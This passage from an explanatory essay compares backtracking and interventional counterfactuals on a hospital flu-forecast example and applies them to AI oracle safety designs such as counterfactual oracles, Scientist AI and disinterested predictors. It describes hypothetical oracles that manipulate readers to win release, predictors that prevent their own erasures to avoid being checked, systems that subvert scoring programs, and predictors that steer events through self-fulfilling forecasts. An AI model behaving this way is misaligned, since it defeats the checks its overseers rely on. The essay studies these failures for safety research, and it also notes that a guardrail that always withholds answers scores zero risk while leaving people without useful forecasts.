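The paper proposes using backtracking for diagnosis, not as a replacement for interventions. Someone who tells a loan applicant to earn $5,000 more needs an intervention, because the applicant is going to change their income and wants to know what will follow. But asking what sort of applicant would have succeeded may reveal more about why the bank turned the applicant down.

### Brighter digits are thicker digits

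For the hospital, anyone can list the pairs by hand, but with images, the equations are neural networks and there are hundreds or more background variables. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation practical by using networks that run in both directions, so a computer can recover the background values from an observed image. One version of the method samples imagined worlds, and another searches for the single most likely one.

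One test of the method used handwritten digits in which thicker strokes tend to be brighter. To show what a particular digit would have looked like had it been brighter, the method produced a digit that was both brighter and thicker. It looks for the smallest total change to the background variables, which here meant making the strokes thicker and also making the digit somewhat brighter than usual for its thickness. An intervention on brightness would have left the thickness unchanged. The backtracking result helps explain how bright digits come about, but it is wrong as a prediction of what happens when someone turns up the brightness on a screen, because the strokes will not get thicker.

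The method requires a known causal diagram and assumes that no hidden common cause connects the variables. The advantage of its version for finding a single most likely world over Lucas and Kemp's rule is that background variables that play no part in bringing about the antecedent stay unchanged, since changing them would add distance for no benefit. Under Lucas and Kemp's rule with a stability of 0.5, the bus crash that filled ten beds two weeks after the forecast would be missing from about half of the imagined winters, although it has nothing to do with whether the director read the forecast.

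### The severe winter, with the season free to change

We can now apply the backtracking method to the winter that the board member and the deputy disagreed about. The season was severe and the director read the forecast. We use Lucas and Kemp's rule to find the chance that the wards would have overflowed if the director had not read it. We write r for the probability that a background variable keeps its actual value.

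Three background variables are relevant. One is the season, which is severe or mild with equal probability. The other two are the director's habits, which cover everything apart from the season that determines whether she reads the forecast, such as holidays and misfiled messages. Her severe-season habit is "read" with probability 0.9, and her mild-season habit is "read" with probability 0.2. The equation for reading uses the habit that matches the season. The wards also have a background variable, but nobody has yet observed the outcome, so its odds are the same whether it is kept or redrawn.

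We know from the actual winter that the season was severe and that the severe-season habit was "read". We know nothing about the mild-season habit, which never came into play this winter. The forecast could go unread in the imagined winter in two ways.

**The season is still severe and the habit is different.** The season is severe if it keeps its value or is redrawn as severe, which has probability r + (1 − r) × 0.5 = (1 + r)/2. The habit must be redrawn as "unread", which has probability (1 − r) × 0.1. Multiplying the two gives 0.05 × (1 + r) × (1 − r).

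**The season is mild.** The season has to be redrawn and come out mild, which has probability (1 − r) × 0.5. The mild-season habit is "unread" with probability 0.8 and does not need to change. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.4 × (1 − r).

Both results contain the factor 1 − r, so it cancels when we compare them. The probability that the season was severe, given that the forecast went unread, is

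0.05 × (1 + r) / (0.05 × (1 + r) + 0.4) = (1 + r) / (9 + r).

When the forecast goes unread, the wards overflow with probability 0.8 in a severe winter and 0.2 in a mild one, so the chance of overflow is 0.2 + 0.6 × (1 + r)/(9 + r).

| Rule | Chance that the imagined season is severe | Chance of overflow |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| r approaching 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
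| Past fixed (intervention) | 1 | 0.80 |

At r = 0 the imagined winter does not depend on the actual one, and the result is 0.27, the same as conditioning gave when the predictor knew nothing about the season. At r = 0.53, the value that best fitted the judgments of Lucas and Kemp's participants, the result is 0.30.

As r rises, the answer stops at 0.32 rather than approaching 0.80, even though a high r means that the past hardly ever changes. With r = 0.99, the forecast goes unread in about 50 of 10,000 imagined winters. In about 10 of those, the season stayed severe and the director's habit changed. In the other 40 or so, the season changed. Raising r makes both kinds rarer by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at about one to four. The antecedent requires that something in the past was different, and r affects only how rare differences are, not which one is more plausible.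 A mild season is a better explanation of an unread forecast than a lapse by a director who rarely lapses in severe winters.

When r is exactly 1, no background variable can change and the forecast is always read, so the question has no answer. Navarre and colleagues have the same problem in their model and treat that case as an intervention. With this convention, the answer for the hospital jumps from 0.32 to 0.80 when r reaches 1.

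Extra information about the actual winter doesn't help either. A predictor that conditions on an observed severe season arrives at 0.80, as an intervention would. The backtracking method also observes the severe season, with certainty, but treats it as a fact about the actual winter and gives the imagined winter its own season. The same difference appears in the pharmacies' orders. With the past fixed, the probability that they were large is 0.90, as in any severe season. In the imagined winter, that probability approaches 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26, as r approaches 1.

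The 0.32 figure also depends on Lucas and Kemp's way of redrawing values. Von Kügelgen and colleagues would permit a rule that gives every variable the same small chance of switching to its other value, however common that value is. A switch in the season and a switch in the severe-season habit are then equally likely, because the habit's usual odds of one in ten no longer make its switch less likely. The forecast goes unread after every switch in the habit but after only 80% of switches in the season, so the season is severe with probability 1/1.8, or 0.56, and the chance of overflow is 0.53. This is nearly midway between the deputy's answer and the board member's, and it depends on a choice of rule that few people asking for a forecast would know they had made.

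### Making the season harder to change than the habits

Lucas and Kemp point out that different background variables could have different stabilities, since psychologists have found that people alter some features of a situation more readily than others when they imagine alternatives. Their own experiments used a single value for simplicity. For the hospital, we can give the season one probability of keeping its value and the director's habits another. The factors of 1 − r then no longer cancel. The odds of a severe season against a mild one become

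0.05 × (1 + season's r) × (1 − habits' r) to 0.4 × (1 − season's r).

With the habits' r at 0.5, raising the season's r has the following effect.

| Season's r | Habits' r | Chance that the imagined season is severe | Chance of overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The season has to be much harder to change than the director's habits, because a mild season starts with a four-to-one advantage as an explanation. A strict ranking overcomes this advantage completely. If the rule is to change the season only when no change in the director's habits could have left the forecast unread, then the season never changes, and the answer is exactly 0.80. Reversing the ranking, so that the habits are harder to change than the season, gives a mild winter and 0.20 with the same causal equations.

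Von Kügelgen and colleagues arrive at a similar result in an appendix that combines the two readings of a counterfactual. They add a switch to each equation that, when on, overrides the equation and sets the variable's value. In the hospital example, the switch on the director's reading could stand for a server fault. If this switch is on in the imagined winter and every other background variable is unchanged, the method reproduces Pearl's answer. An intervention is then a special case of backtracking in which the antecedent is traced to a cause unconnected with anything else in the model, such as a random device that deletes the forecast.

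The ranking needs a justification. Probability can't provide one, because a mild season is the likelier explanation, and neither can the psychology of what people find easy to imagine differently, because that depends so much on the wording. The obvious reason for protecting the season, that the director's reading the forecast could not have affected it, is also the reason for keeping the past fixed, so anyone who accepts it could have used an intervention from the start. The deputy wants to know what an unread forecast would have been a sign of, and so has no reason to accept it.

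The ranking can also fail when it is applied to the wrong variables. For example, the friend's phone calls about bad strains sometimes prompt the director to read the forecast. If the model's author has no data on the calls, they end up among her habits. If her habits are then ranked as easy to change, the method can attribute the unread forecast to the absence of a call, and so to a milder strain, in a season that is still officially severe. An intervention on her reading doesn't change the strain, even if the model omits it.

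## AI predictors whose answers are erased at random, 2017 to 2019

Several years before von Kügelgen and colleagues added a switch to an equation, AI safety researchers proposed a physical counterpart to it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an AI system, called an oracle, that can only answer questions. A random device occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle is scored only on erased answers. Its best answer therefore describes a world in which nobody reads that answer. How the device selects answers to erase determines whether that world has the same past as ours.

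### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release it, and that being released earns it the highest possible score. If the oracle is scored on answers that people read, it scores highest by giving that answer. They propose a design called the counterfactual oracle.

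1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. With some small probability, the device erases the answer. Call this event E.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators give the oracle a score of zero and shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. A program stores it, waits for the true value of F and calculates the score.

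The score is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)², the negative squared error.

The expected score is the probability of an erasure times the expected value of S given an erasure. The oracle's answer doesn't affect the probability of an erasure, so the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that the device erased the answer. After an erasure nobody knows what the answer was, so E(F | E) is the same for every o, and the oracle cannot improve its score by using its answer to influence F.

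For the hospital, let F be 1 if the wards overflow and 0 if they don't. Suppose that the season is severe and that the director postpones operations only if the forecast is above 0.5. The chance of overflow is 0.4 if she postpones and 0.8 if she doesn't. If the oracle is scored on forecasts that she reads, a forecast of 0.8 leads her to postpone and scores −0.40 on average. The best forecast is 0.5, which scores −0.25. She then doesn't postpone, and the wards overflow with probability 0.8, so the forecast is wrong and she is worse off. If the oracle is scored only on erased forecasts, 0.8 scores −0.16 on average and 0.5 scores −0.25, so the best forecast is 0.8.

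Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the prediction, the network learns to predict 6, and once investors see this the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A self-consistent forecast, one that would still be correct after publication, would be 10.5. The gap between 6 and 7.8 is the effect of publishing the forecast, so more training would not reduce it. The experiment assumes that erasures are unrelated to how well a company would do, so it tests the scoring but not the choice between the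 two readings of the counterfactual.

The program can score an erased answer only if it can measure the outcome. A question about whether a medical treatment works gets a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Armstrong gave a more elaborate example in 2019, in a post titled *Contest* that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such systems. In it, funders want to know which of many AI safety teams to support. They commit to choosing two teams at random after an erasure, funding both for a year and comparing the results. They then ask the program which team would most consistently win such comparisons. The forecast therefore depends on what people plan to do if the answer is erased, which they must decide before asking.

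### Predicting what follows an erasure signal

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward, or whether a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence would be enough. Armstrong (2019) replied in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it would.

The system receives a history h of past observations and predictions, and predicts the next observation. Some of its predictions are erased before anyone sees them, and the system then receives a special signal, e. In Armstrong's design, the system always gives the best prediction for h followed by e, whether or not an erasure is going to happen. Given h and e, the probability of each possible observation must not depend on what the system predicted. If the system has a causal model of the world, it can condition on the erasure itself instead of the signal.

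Armstrong's requirement prevents a prediction from influencing its own target but doesn't prevent the erasure from being evidence about the season. Suppose the hospital has no random device and the system receives e whenever the director leaves the forecast unread. Nobody reads the forecast in those winters, so its content makes no difference and the requirement holds. But a system with no information about the season would still answer 0.27, which is the kind of answer the deputy gives.

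Armstrong suggests comparing the prediction given h alone with the prediction given h and e to see how much influence the prediction has. The result also depends on the source of the signal. If e means that the director chose not to read the forecast, the comparison is between 0.31 and 0.27, and reading it seems to make overflow more likely. If a random device produces e, the comparison is between 0.31 and 0.50, which correctly shows that the forecast protects the wards.

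### What the coin changes

Suppose now that a device in the mail server deletes 1% of the forecasts at random, and that the director reads all the others. Only the device determines whether she reads a forecast.

The coin flip that decides whether the forecast is deleted shares no causes with ward overflow, so a deleted forecast is not evidence of a mild winter. Conditioning on the forecast being unread therefore gives a 0.50 chance of overflow, the same as intervening to make it unread. If the predictor's input shows that the season is severe, both methods give 0.80.

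The backtracking reading can now give the same answer, 0.80. If the season was severe and the director read the forecast, the coin is the only background variable that could have stopped her. A rule that changes as little as possible therefore changes the coin and leaves the season severe. The deputy can no longer say that if the director hadn't read the forecast, there can't have been much flu, because the director would have missed a deleted message in any season.

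Some backtracking rules, such as Lucas and Kemp's, change more than necessary. Their rule, with stability r, sometimes redraws the season even though the coin fully explains why the forecast was unread. Under this rule, the imagined season is severe with probability (1 + r)/2, and the chance of overflow is 0.5 + 0.3r.

| Question | Her habits decide whether she reads | A coin decides |
|---|---|---|
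| Season unknown, conditioning on "unread" | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Season unknown, intervention | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Severe winter, past fixed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Severe winter, Lucas and Kemp's rule, r = 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Severe winter, Lucas and Kemp's rule, r approaching 1 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

With the coin, the backtracking answer moves towards the non-backtracking one as r rises, instead of stopping at 0.32.

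Erasing forecasts at random is not enough if the question is still what happens when a forecast is unread. Suppose the director returns to her old habits while the device still deletes 1% of forecasts. Conditioning on "erased" gives 0.50, but conditioning on "unread" still gives 0.27, because she ignored nearly all the unread forecasts. Backtracking from "unread" in a severe winter gives at most 0.33. A developer who scored the predictor on every unread forecast to get more training data would therefore get the deputy's answer again.

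### Keeping the coin independent

In an earlier post, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano had explained why the choice has to be unpredictable. He described a learning system whose developers check a random subset of its decisions, chosen only after the system has made them, and train it on the results. If the system can't predict which decisions will be checked, it can't treat those cases differently, so good behaviour on the checked cases implies good behaviour on the others. He thought this was more than most systems at the time needed, and that researchers would rarely need a cryptographically secure random number generator, but he wanted a method that would still work for much more capable systems.

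People can also undo the coin's independence after the draw. Staff may be tempted to recover a deleted forecast from a backup, especially in a bad winter, when losing it is most frustrating. If they recover half of the deleted forecasts in severe winters and none in mild ones, only a third of the winters whose forecasts stay erased are severe. A predictor with no information about the season would then answer 0.40 instead of 0.50.

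The predictor must also be unable to affect the random draw that decides whether its answer is erased. With the squared-error score, an erased answer scores at most zero, while an answer that people read always scores zero. A predictor that could influence the draw would score better by preventing erasures, and its forecasts would then rarely be checked.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the design in ordinary machine learning terms. An erasure means that the developers have selected that question for training. The system never stops learning. The developers may look at the question but not at the system's answer until they calculate the error, so that it does not influence the correct answer they establish.

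Random erasure also separates a system that forecasts what will actually happen from one that forecasts what would happen after an erasure. Both would do equally well on records from before the predictor existed, because its forecasts could not have affected those outcomes. In a severe season with a 1% chance of erasure, the first system reports about 0.40, because the director nearly always reads the forecast. When the forecast is erased, this report scores −0.32 on average, against −0.16 for reporting 0.80, so training favours the second system. The training is slow, because a hospital that receives one forecast each winter would wait a century, on average, for its first erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which the erasure happens only in the model that the system uses for planning, so no real forecast has to be erased.

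Dai thought that Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call their designs "both safe and useful". Training might produce a system that does something other than minimise its error on the current question. A hostile government or another AI could also gain control of the record of outcomes, and the forecasts would then suit whoever controlled it. In the comments, Alex Turner added that the scoring program is a physical machine that receives the erased answer. A sufficiently capable system might find an answer that subverts it, which is the same problem as confining the system in the first place. Dai conceded part of this point. No person reads an erased forecast, but the scoring program still processes it, and the design's guarantee assumes that the program can't be manipulated.

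### A second forecast and a shared coin

Now suppose that the city's health department receives a flu forecast from its own predictor and sends nurses to treat patients at home when it reads the forecast. In a severe season, the wards now overflow with probability 0.8 if neither institution reads its forecast, 0.6 if only one does, and 0.4 if both do. Each institution reads every forecast that arrives, and everyone knows that the season is severe.

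If each institution has its own coin, which erases 1% of its forecasts, an erased hospital forecast gives no information about whether the department's was erased. The department still reads its forecast 99% of the time, so the chance of overflow is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.602. Intervening on the director's reading also gives 0.602.

To save money, the hospital and the department might instead share a device that erases both forecasts together in 1% of winters. The chance of overflow given an erasure is then 0.8. Intervening on the director's reading alone still gives a 0.602 chance of overflow, because deleting her message by hand doesn't affect the device, and the department reads its own forecast as usual.

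For a winter in which both institutions read their forecasts, the numbers are slightly different because we know what the department did.

| Coins | Conditioning on the hospital's erasure | Intervening on the director's reading | Both read: past fixed | Both read: smallest backtracking change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shared | 0.8 | 0.602 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In the bottom right cell, only the shared coin could have kept the forecast from the director. On the backtracking reading, the coin must therefore have come out differently, so the department loses its forecast too.

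The shared coin is just as random as the separate ones, but it is a common cause, because it influences both whether the director reads her forecast and, through the department, the wards. A random device shares no causes with the outcome, but it may affect the outcome in ways the designer did not have in mind. Intervening on the shared coin instead of on the director's reading gives 0.8, the same as conditioning. So the disagreement is about whether "the forecast goes unread" refers to the coin or only to the director's message.

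A single hospital can have the same problem. Suppose the mail server notifies the director when it deletes a forecast, and she then postpones operations as a precaution half of the time. In the original model with one forecast, the chance of overflow after an erasure in a severe season is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, compared with 0.8 if she isn't notified. Armstrong's requirement still holds, because the director's precaution doesn't depend on the erased forecast's content.

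The better forecast for the two institutions, 0.6 or 0.8, depends on what it is for. The hospital's board needs about 0.6 to decide whether to keep paying for its own forecast, while a health minister who wants to know what the city would face if nobody had a forecast needs 0.8.

### Predictors that learn from one another

Armstrong and O'Rourke recognised one form of this problem and warned against asking another oracle the same question after an erasure. If E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the two oracles' answers, the oracle consulted first would forecast E(F | E₁), while the user wants E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value with neither answer read. In the one-hospital model, suppose the director always turns to a backup predictor, with its own 1% coin, when the device deletes her usual forecast. In a severe season, her usual predictor then does best by reporting 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.404,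 because if its forecast is deleted, she will almost certainly read the backup's. In his contest rules, Armstrong said that entrants generally could not use other oracles on the same problem, and that anyone who wanted to run several had to justify it.

A user who follows this rule can't make everyone else follow it. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle makes its own forecast as if nobody will read it, but takes into account that people will read the other's. Rubi and Johannes argue that the only stable outcome is a self-confirming forecast, which the design was supposed to prevent.

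One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's fictional companies earns 6 if nobody sees a prediction. Suppose two investment firms each have an oracle, and each oracle's answer has a separate 1% chance of being erased. Investors respond to whichever prediction they can see. Both oracles begin by predicting 6.

When one firm's coin erases its prediction, investors still see the other firm's prediction of 6, and the company earns 7.8. The first firm's oracle learns to predict 7.8. The other firm's oracle then trains on cases where investors saw 7.8, and learns to predict 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. If the firms keep taking turns, the predictions rise to 9.53, then 9.92. They settle at about 10.39, slightly below the self-consistent forecast of 10.5, because both predictions are occasionally erased at once. If the firms share one coin, investors see no prediction whenever the oracles are scored, and both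 oracles learn to predict 6.

Neither oracle in this example gains anything by steering the company, since its own answer never affects its own score. The two still push the company up together, because each trains on a world that the other has influenced. The outcome would be worse for the founder whose startup succeeds with probability 10% or 90% depending on the forecast. If both oracles began near 10%, they would stay there, and the same is true of 90%. So if separate coins decided the erasures, both futures would remain possible, and the oracles' starting points would determine which one she got.

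Even a single firm can create this problem by asking the same thing in several ways. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to rephrase an important question until they get an answer, so the answers that aren't erased roughly reveal the one that was. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design partly solves this by allowing many questions under one erasure, with a total score of I_E × (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + …). A firm can then use a shared coin by putting all its related questions into one batch. A commenter on *Contest* suggested a stricter rule, that after the erasure of a forecast covering the next N days, its user should stop consulting any oracle for N days.

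Neither remedy works across institutions unless they all agree to it. Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding self-confirming forecasts requires a counterfactual in which oracles don't and can't exist. The shared coin suggests that this is stronger than necessary, since the example only requires that all the relevant forecasts go unread on the same occasion. But it is hard to cover every relevant forecast, because these include the predictions of rival companies' and foreign governments' systems, and ordinary human forecasters can also make their predictions come true. Rubi and Johannes point out that the developer has no training data for a world without any oracles, because no device can erase every oracle and then record what happens.

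## Predictors that treat their own output as an intervention, 2021 to 2026

Random erasure requires building and protecting a device, and the predictor learns only from the rare occasions when the device acts. A predictor with a causal model of the world could instead suppose that its answer had been deleted, or had been a different number, and work out what would follow without treating the change as evidence about earlier events. Several designs published since 2021 use something like this, but they differ in what the predictor should suppose.

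### Mistaking an output for evidence

A language model is a sequence model, meaning that it predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it. When it writes an answer, it predicts each word partly from the words it has already written. In 2021, Pedro Ortega and colleagues described an error that can result. The model learned from records of people who had reasons for what they wrote, often reasons that the records don't show, so it learned to treat written words as evidence about the world. It then treats its own words as evidence too.

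Suppose an experienced nurse walked the hospital's wards each autumn for many years and wrote "severe" or "mild" in a logbook, and was right in 90% of the winters of each kind. A model learns from the logbook and from records of how the winters turned out. It can't walk the wards, so when asked to write this year's entry, it writes "severe" half of the time, as often as she did. If it writes "severe" and is then asks how likely a severe season is, it reads that entry and answers 90%. The chance is still 50%, because the entry was effectively random. The model would also put the chance of overflow if nobody frees any beds at 74% instead of 50%.

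The remedy is for the model to treat its own output as an intervention. Writing "severe" may then change its prediction of what the director will do after reading the entry, but not its estimate of the flu's severity. Ortega and colleagues proposed a training method for this called counterfactual teaching. Ordinary training scores the model's prediction against the recorded word, then continues the text from that recorded word. Counterfactual teaching instead continues from the model's own word and scores that word against what the expert would have written. In these sequences, the model's entries appear in both severe and mild winters, so it learns not to treat them as the nurse's.

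### An assumption written into the question

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that answers questions of the form "given X, how probable is Y?" X includes the assumption that the system's output has no influence. For example, the user might state in X that the AI is cut off from its environment. The paper calls such queries counterfactual and requires only that the imagined scenario be consistent.

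As described, this is conditioning. The paper defines the answer as the probability that X and Y both happen, divided by the probability of X, and the query doesn't hold the causes of X fixed. If X includes "the director doesn't read this forecast", the formula gives the deputy's 0.27. The paper's example, in which someone deletes the output immediately, is safer because deletions often have causes unrelated to flu, but the predictor still has to guess why anyone would delete it. In the paper's design, the system also builds causal theories, which could support an intervention, but the user would have to request one, and including an assumption in X doesn't do that.

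Conditioning also fails when X is impossible, because the conditional probability is then zero divided by zero and any answer satisfies the training objective. The paper treats this as a safety problem too, since a system free to choose among answers could use that freedom to steer events. It proposes a guardrail, a separate check on the system's inputs and outputs, to reject premises that are impossible or less likely than some small threshold.

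That safeguard conflicts with the purpose of a no-influence forecast, because the more people rely on a predictor, the less likely its answer is to have no influence. Suppose the director becomes so diligent that she misses the forecast in only one of every 10,000 severe seasons and one of every 100 mild ones. Conditioning on "unread" then gives a 0.21 chance of overflow. Swapping the two rates gives 0.79. No hospital has enough winters on record to tell these cases apart. An intervention gives 0.50 in both. A guardrail that rejected improbable premises would block the forecast, most often at the hospitals that use it most.

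The paper adds a second check, in which another copy of the system judges whether revealing the answer would cause harm. This copy has to assume that people will read the answer, so it can't rely on the same premise as the first copy.

### What counts as the past

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, replace the assumption with an intervention. Their predictor, Q, estimates probabilities from a fixed set of training data. It must answer questions of the form Q(y | x, do(answer = q)), the probability of y in context x if an intervention set the released answer to q. They also require that no learning signal flow from the released answer back into the predictor. Heitzig identifies such a signal as the mechanism of counterfactual teaching.

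An answer can be set even if the predictor would never have given it, so the problem of dividing by zero does not arise for the answer itself. To teach the notation, Bengio and colleagues suggest training on questions generated from small causal diagrams and on toy situations in which a prediction influences what it predicts. They acknowledge that the formal language defining their model does not yet include do(), and they only sketch how to add it.

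The intended rule is that adding do(answer = q) to a question may change the predictor's beliefs about future variables but not about past ones. This sounds like Lewis's fixed past, but here the past consists of the training data, the causal models under consideration, and every variable that could have caused something in the data under at least one of those models, regardless of dates. Everything else is future, and this always includes the released answers, because the design excludes any model in which they cause the data used to train the predictor.

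Under this definition, oddly, some events that happened before the hospital's forecast can count as future. Suppose the training data ends in June, the flu season begins in October, and the forecast appears in November. Bengio and colleagues don't allow causes to come later than their effects, so neither the season nor the pharmacies' October orders can have caused any record from June or earlier, and both count as future. The rule about the past therefore doesn't stop the predictor from revising its beliefs about either when it supposes a different answer.

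Their other demand is that the predictor answer interventional questions correctly. A forecast doesn't cause flu, so a predictor that meets this demand leaves the season unchanged, whether the season falls before or after the end of the training data. A developer who tested only whether beliefs about the training period stayed the same could miss a predictor that gets this wrong. The test should also cover the months between the end of the data and the forecast, because the common causes that matter to the director occur then.

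If the hospital later records how the wards fared, Bengio and colleagues allow those records to be added to a larger dataset for training a new predictor. The old forecasts may have caused some of that data, so they are part of the new predictor's past. The new predictor has to infer, for instance, that a quiet January followed an alarming forecast and a round of postponed operations.

### "If you were to output q"

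LawZero's non-technical report of March 2026, by Fornasiere and colleagues, describes the training questions. The trainers tell the predictor that it may in fact give a different answer, then ask it for the probability of an event "if you were to output q as the answer to this query". They repeat the question for different values of q. The question is counterfactual, but the imagined answer has all its usual effects, so this is not a no-influence question. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate replies to such questions remains an open problem.

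One difficulty is that "if you were to output q" has a backtracking reading, just as "if nobody read it" does. Suppose the hospital's predictor normally receives infection data and reports 0.8 in severe seasons and 0.2 in mild ones. The director postpones operations whenever the report is above 0.5. Before the data arrives, someone asks the predictor what would follow each report.

| Supposed report | Chance of overflow, intervening | Chance of overflow, conditioning |
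|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

If the predictor conditions on having reported 0.2, it infers that the infection data showed a mild season. The wards then overflow with probability 0.20, so the report looks perfectly accurate. If it instead supposes that something set the report to 0.2 regardless of the data, the season is as likely to be severe as mild. The director postpones nothing, and the wards overflow half the time. A predictor that chose its reports by conditioning could therefore settle on 0.2 without looking at any evidence. This is the same error made by the model that took its own logbook entry as true.

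Heitzig remarks that conditioning and intervening differ only when the predictor models the process that generates its own report. The 0.20 in the table depends on the predictor knowing that its reports normally follow the infection data. If someone hands it the number 0.2 to consider, and its model doesn't include where reports come from, nothing connects the number to the season. Conditioning then changes only what the director does, and gives 0.50, the same as intervening.

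He concludes that his own results don't depend on the distinction and uses the simpler notation. But the exemption may not last. A capable predictor trained on a wide range of text is likely to learn how predictors work, and its data may include its predecessors' reports and the evidence behind them. It would then have an account of why it might report 0.2, even if nobody intended this.

### Answers that remain correct after release

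Once a predictor can say what would follow each possible answer, somebody still has to choose which answer to release. A self-consistent forecast meets the condition

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

where q is both the released number and the estimate of what then happens. Because several numbers may satisfy this, or none, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to what they call the Scaffold, ordinary program code outside the predictor, and require it to follow explicit criteria that people can audit. When several numbers are self-consistent, it might prefer the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. When none is, it can release the number with the smallest gap between the two sides of the equation. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the consistent answer that commits least about the future.

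The choice of written accuracy criterion can change the outcome being forecast. In a severe season, the hospital has no self-consistent forecast, because a report above the director's threshold of 0.5 leads to a 0.4 chance of overflow and any other report leads to 0.8. If the predictor reports in whole percentages and minimises the gap between its report and the resulting chance of overflow, the Scaffold releases 51%. The director then postpones operations, and the forecast is 11 points too high. Minimising the expected squared error gives 50% instead, as it did for the oracle whose published answers were scored. The director then postpones nothing, and the chance of overflow is 80% rather than 40%. An auditor could easily approve either criterion, since both measure accuracy.

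Bengio and colleagues use a stylised example to examine whether a predictor could exploit the freedom to choose among self-consistent forecasts. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance of a step right equals the released forecast if that forecast is between one quarter and three quarters. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-consistent. A predictor could steer the marker toward position 10 by forecasting that a step right is more likely whenever the marker is below 10 and that a step left is more likely whenever it is above 10, and every forecast would be accurate.

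Treating the forecast as an intervention doesn't prevent this, since the predictor is right about what each forecast would cause. Bengio and colleagues also rely on consequence-invariance, which means roughly that training must not distinguish between futures that the predictor's starting assumptions treat as interchangeable. Left and right are interchangeable here, so any pull towards position 10 from one side has to come with an equal pull towards position −10 from the other. A predictor that meets this condition can't steer the marker to 10 from everywhere. They acknowledge that it could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, and that the condition is hard to test from a predictor's behaviour alone.

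### Withholding an answer as the baseline for harm

The 2026 design uses a world without a forecast to check answers, not to produce them. Before the system releases a number, a guardrail compares an intervention that sets the answer to that number with one that sets it to "noprediction", a special value meaning that the system withholds its answer. The guardrail compares the log-odds of a specified harm under the two interventions. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. If releasing the number would raise the log-odds of the harm by at least a set threshold, the system withholds it. Decreases count as zero. Bengio and colleagues then compare the whole guarded system with one that never answers, because many releases that are acceptable separately could add up to a serious harm.

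Suppose the harm in the hospital example is an overflow and nobody knows the season. If the system releases the forecast and the director reads it, the chance of overflow is 0.25. If the system withholds it, the chance is 0.50. Releasing the forecast lowers the log-odds of overflow from 0 to −1.10, so the guardrail allows the release.

A guardrail that conditioned on reading instead would repeat the auditor's mistake. In the hospital's records, the rate is 35% when the forecast was read and 27% when it was not. These rates correspond to log-odds of −0.64 and −1.01, so reading seems to raise the log-odds by 0.37. A guardrail with a threshold below 0.37 would block the forecast.

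The baseline is also a refusal that people can see, and the refusal itself may give them information. The director who learned that a forecast had been deleted postponed operations half the time, and she might do the same if the system declined to answer. Setting the answer to "noprediction" therefore shows what happens when people knowingly consult the system and get no answer, which can differ from what happens when nobody knows about a forecast.

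Bengio and colleagues state that the measure is based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and that cases in which withholding is risky need a separate analysis. The flu forecast is such a case. A system that never answered would have a measured risk of zero, even though the wards would overflow in half of all winters.

### The question from someone who means to read the answer

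Heitzig thinks a forecast should keep its influence, since people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answers. He worries about the oracle's freedom to choose among several self-fulfilling answers. He also objects that a forecast made as if it will have no influence describes the wrong world, as the founder's case showed earlier, and that anyone who asks already expects to read the answer.

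The objection must rest on more than the false premise, because every counterfactual about the past has one, and the hospital's board learns something useful from asking about a winter without the forecast. The objection has force because the asker will use the answer to make a decision after reading it, while the imagined world has no reader. How much this matters depends on what else differs between the two worlds.

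Under the non-backtracking interpretation, the forecast omits only the effect of the recipient reading it, which she can often estimate herself. A director who hears that the chance of overflow is 0.80 if nobody acts knows roughly what postponing operations achieves, and can work out that it lowers the chance to 0.40. The founder can't do this as easily, because her forecast acts through her own confidence and her investors' beliefs, and she has no simple way to estimate how they would all respond to a particular number. Heitzig's objection is therefore strong in her case even when the past is held fixed.

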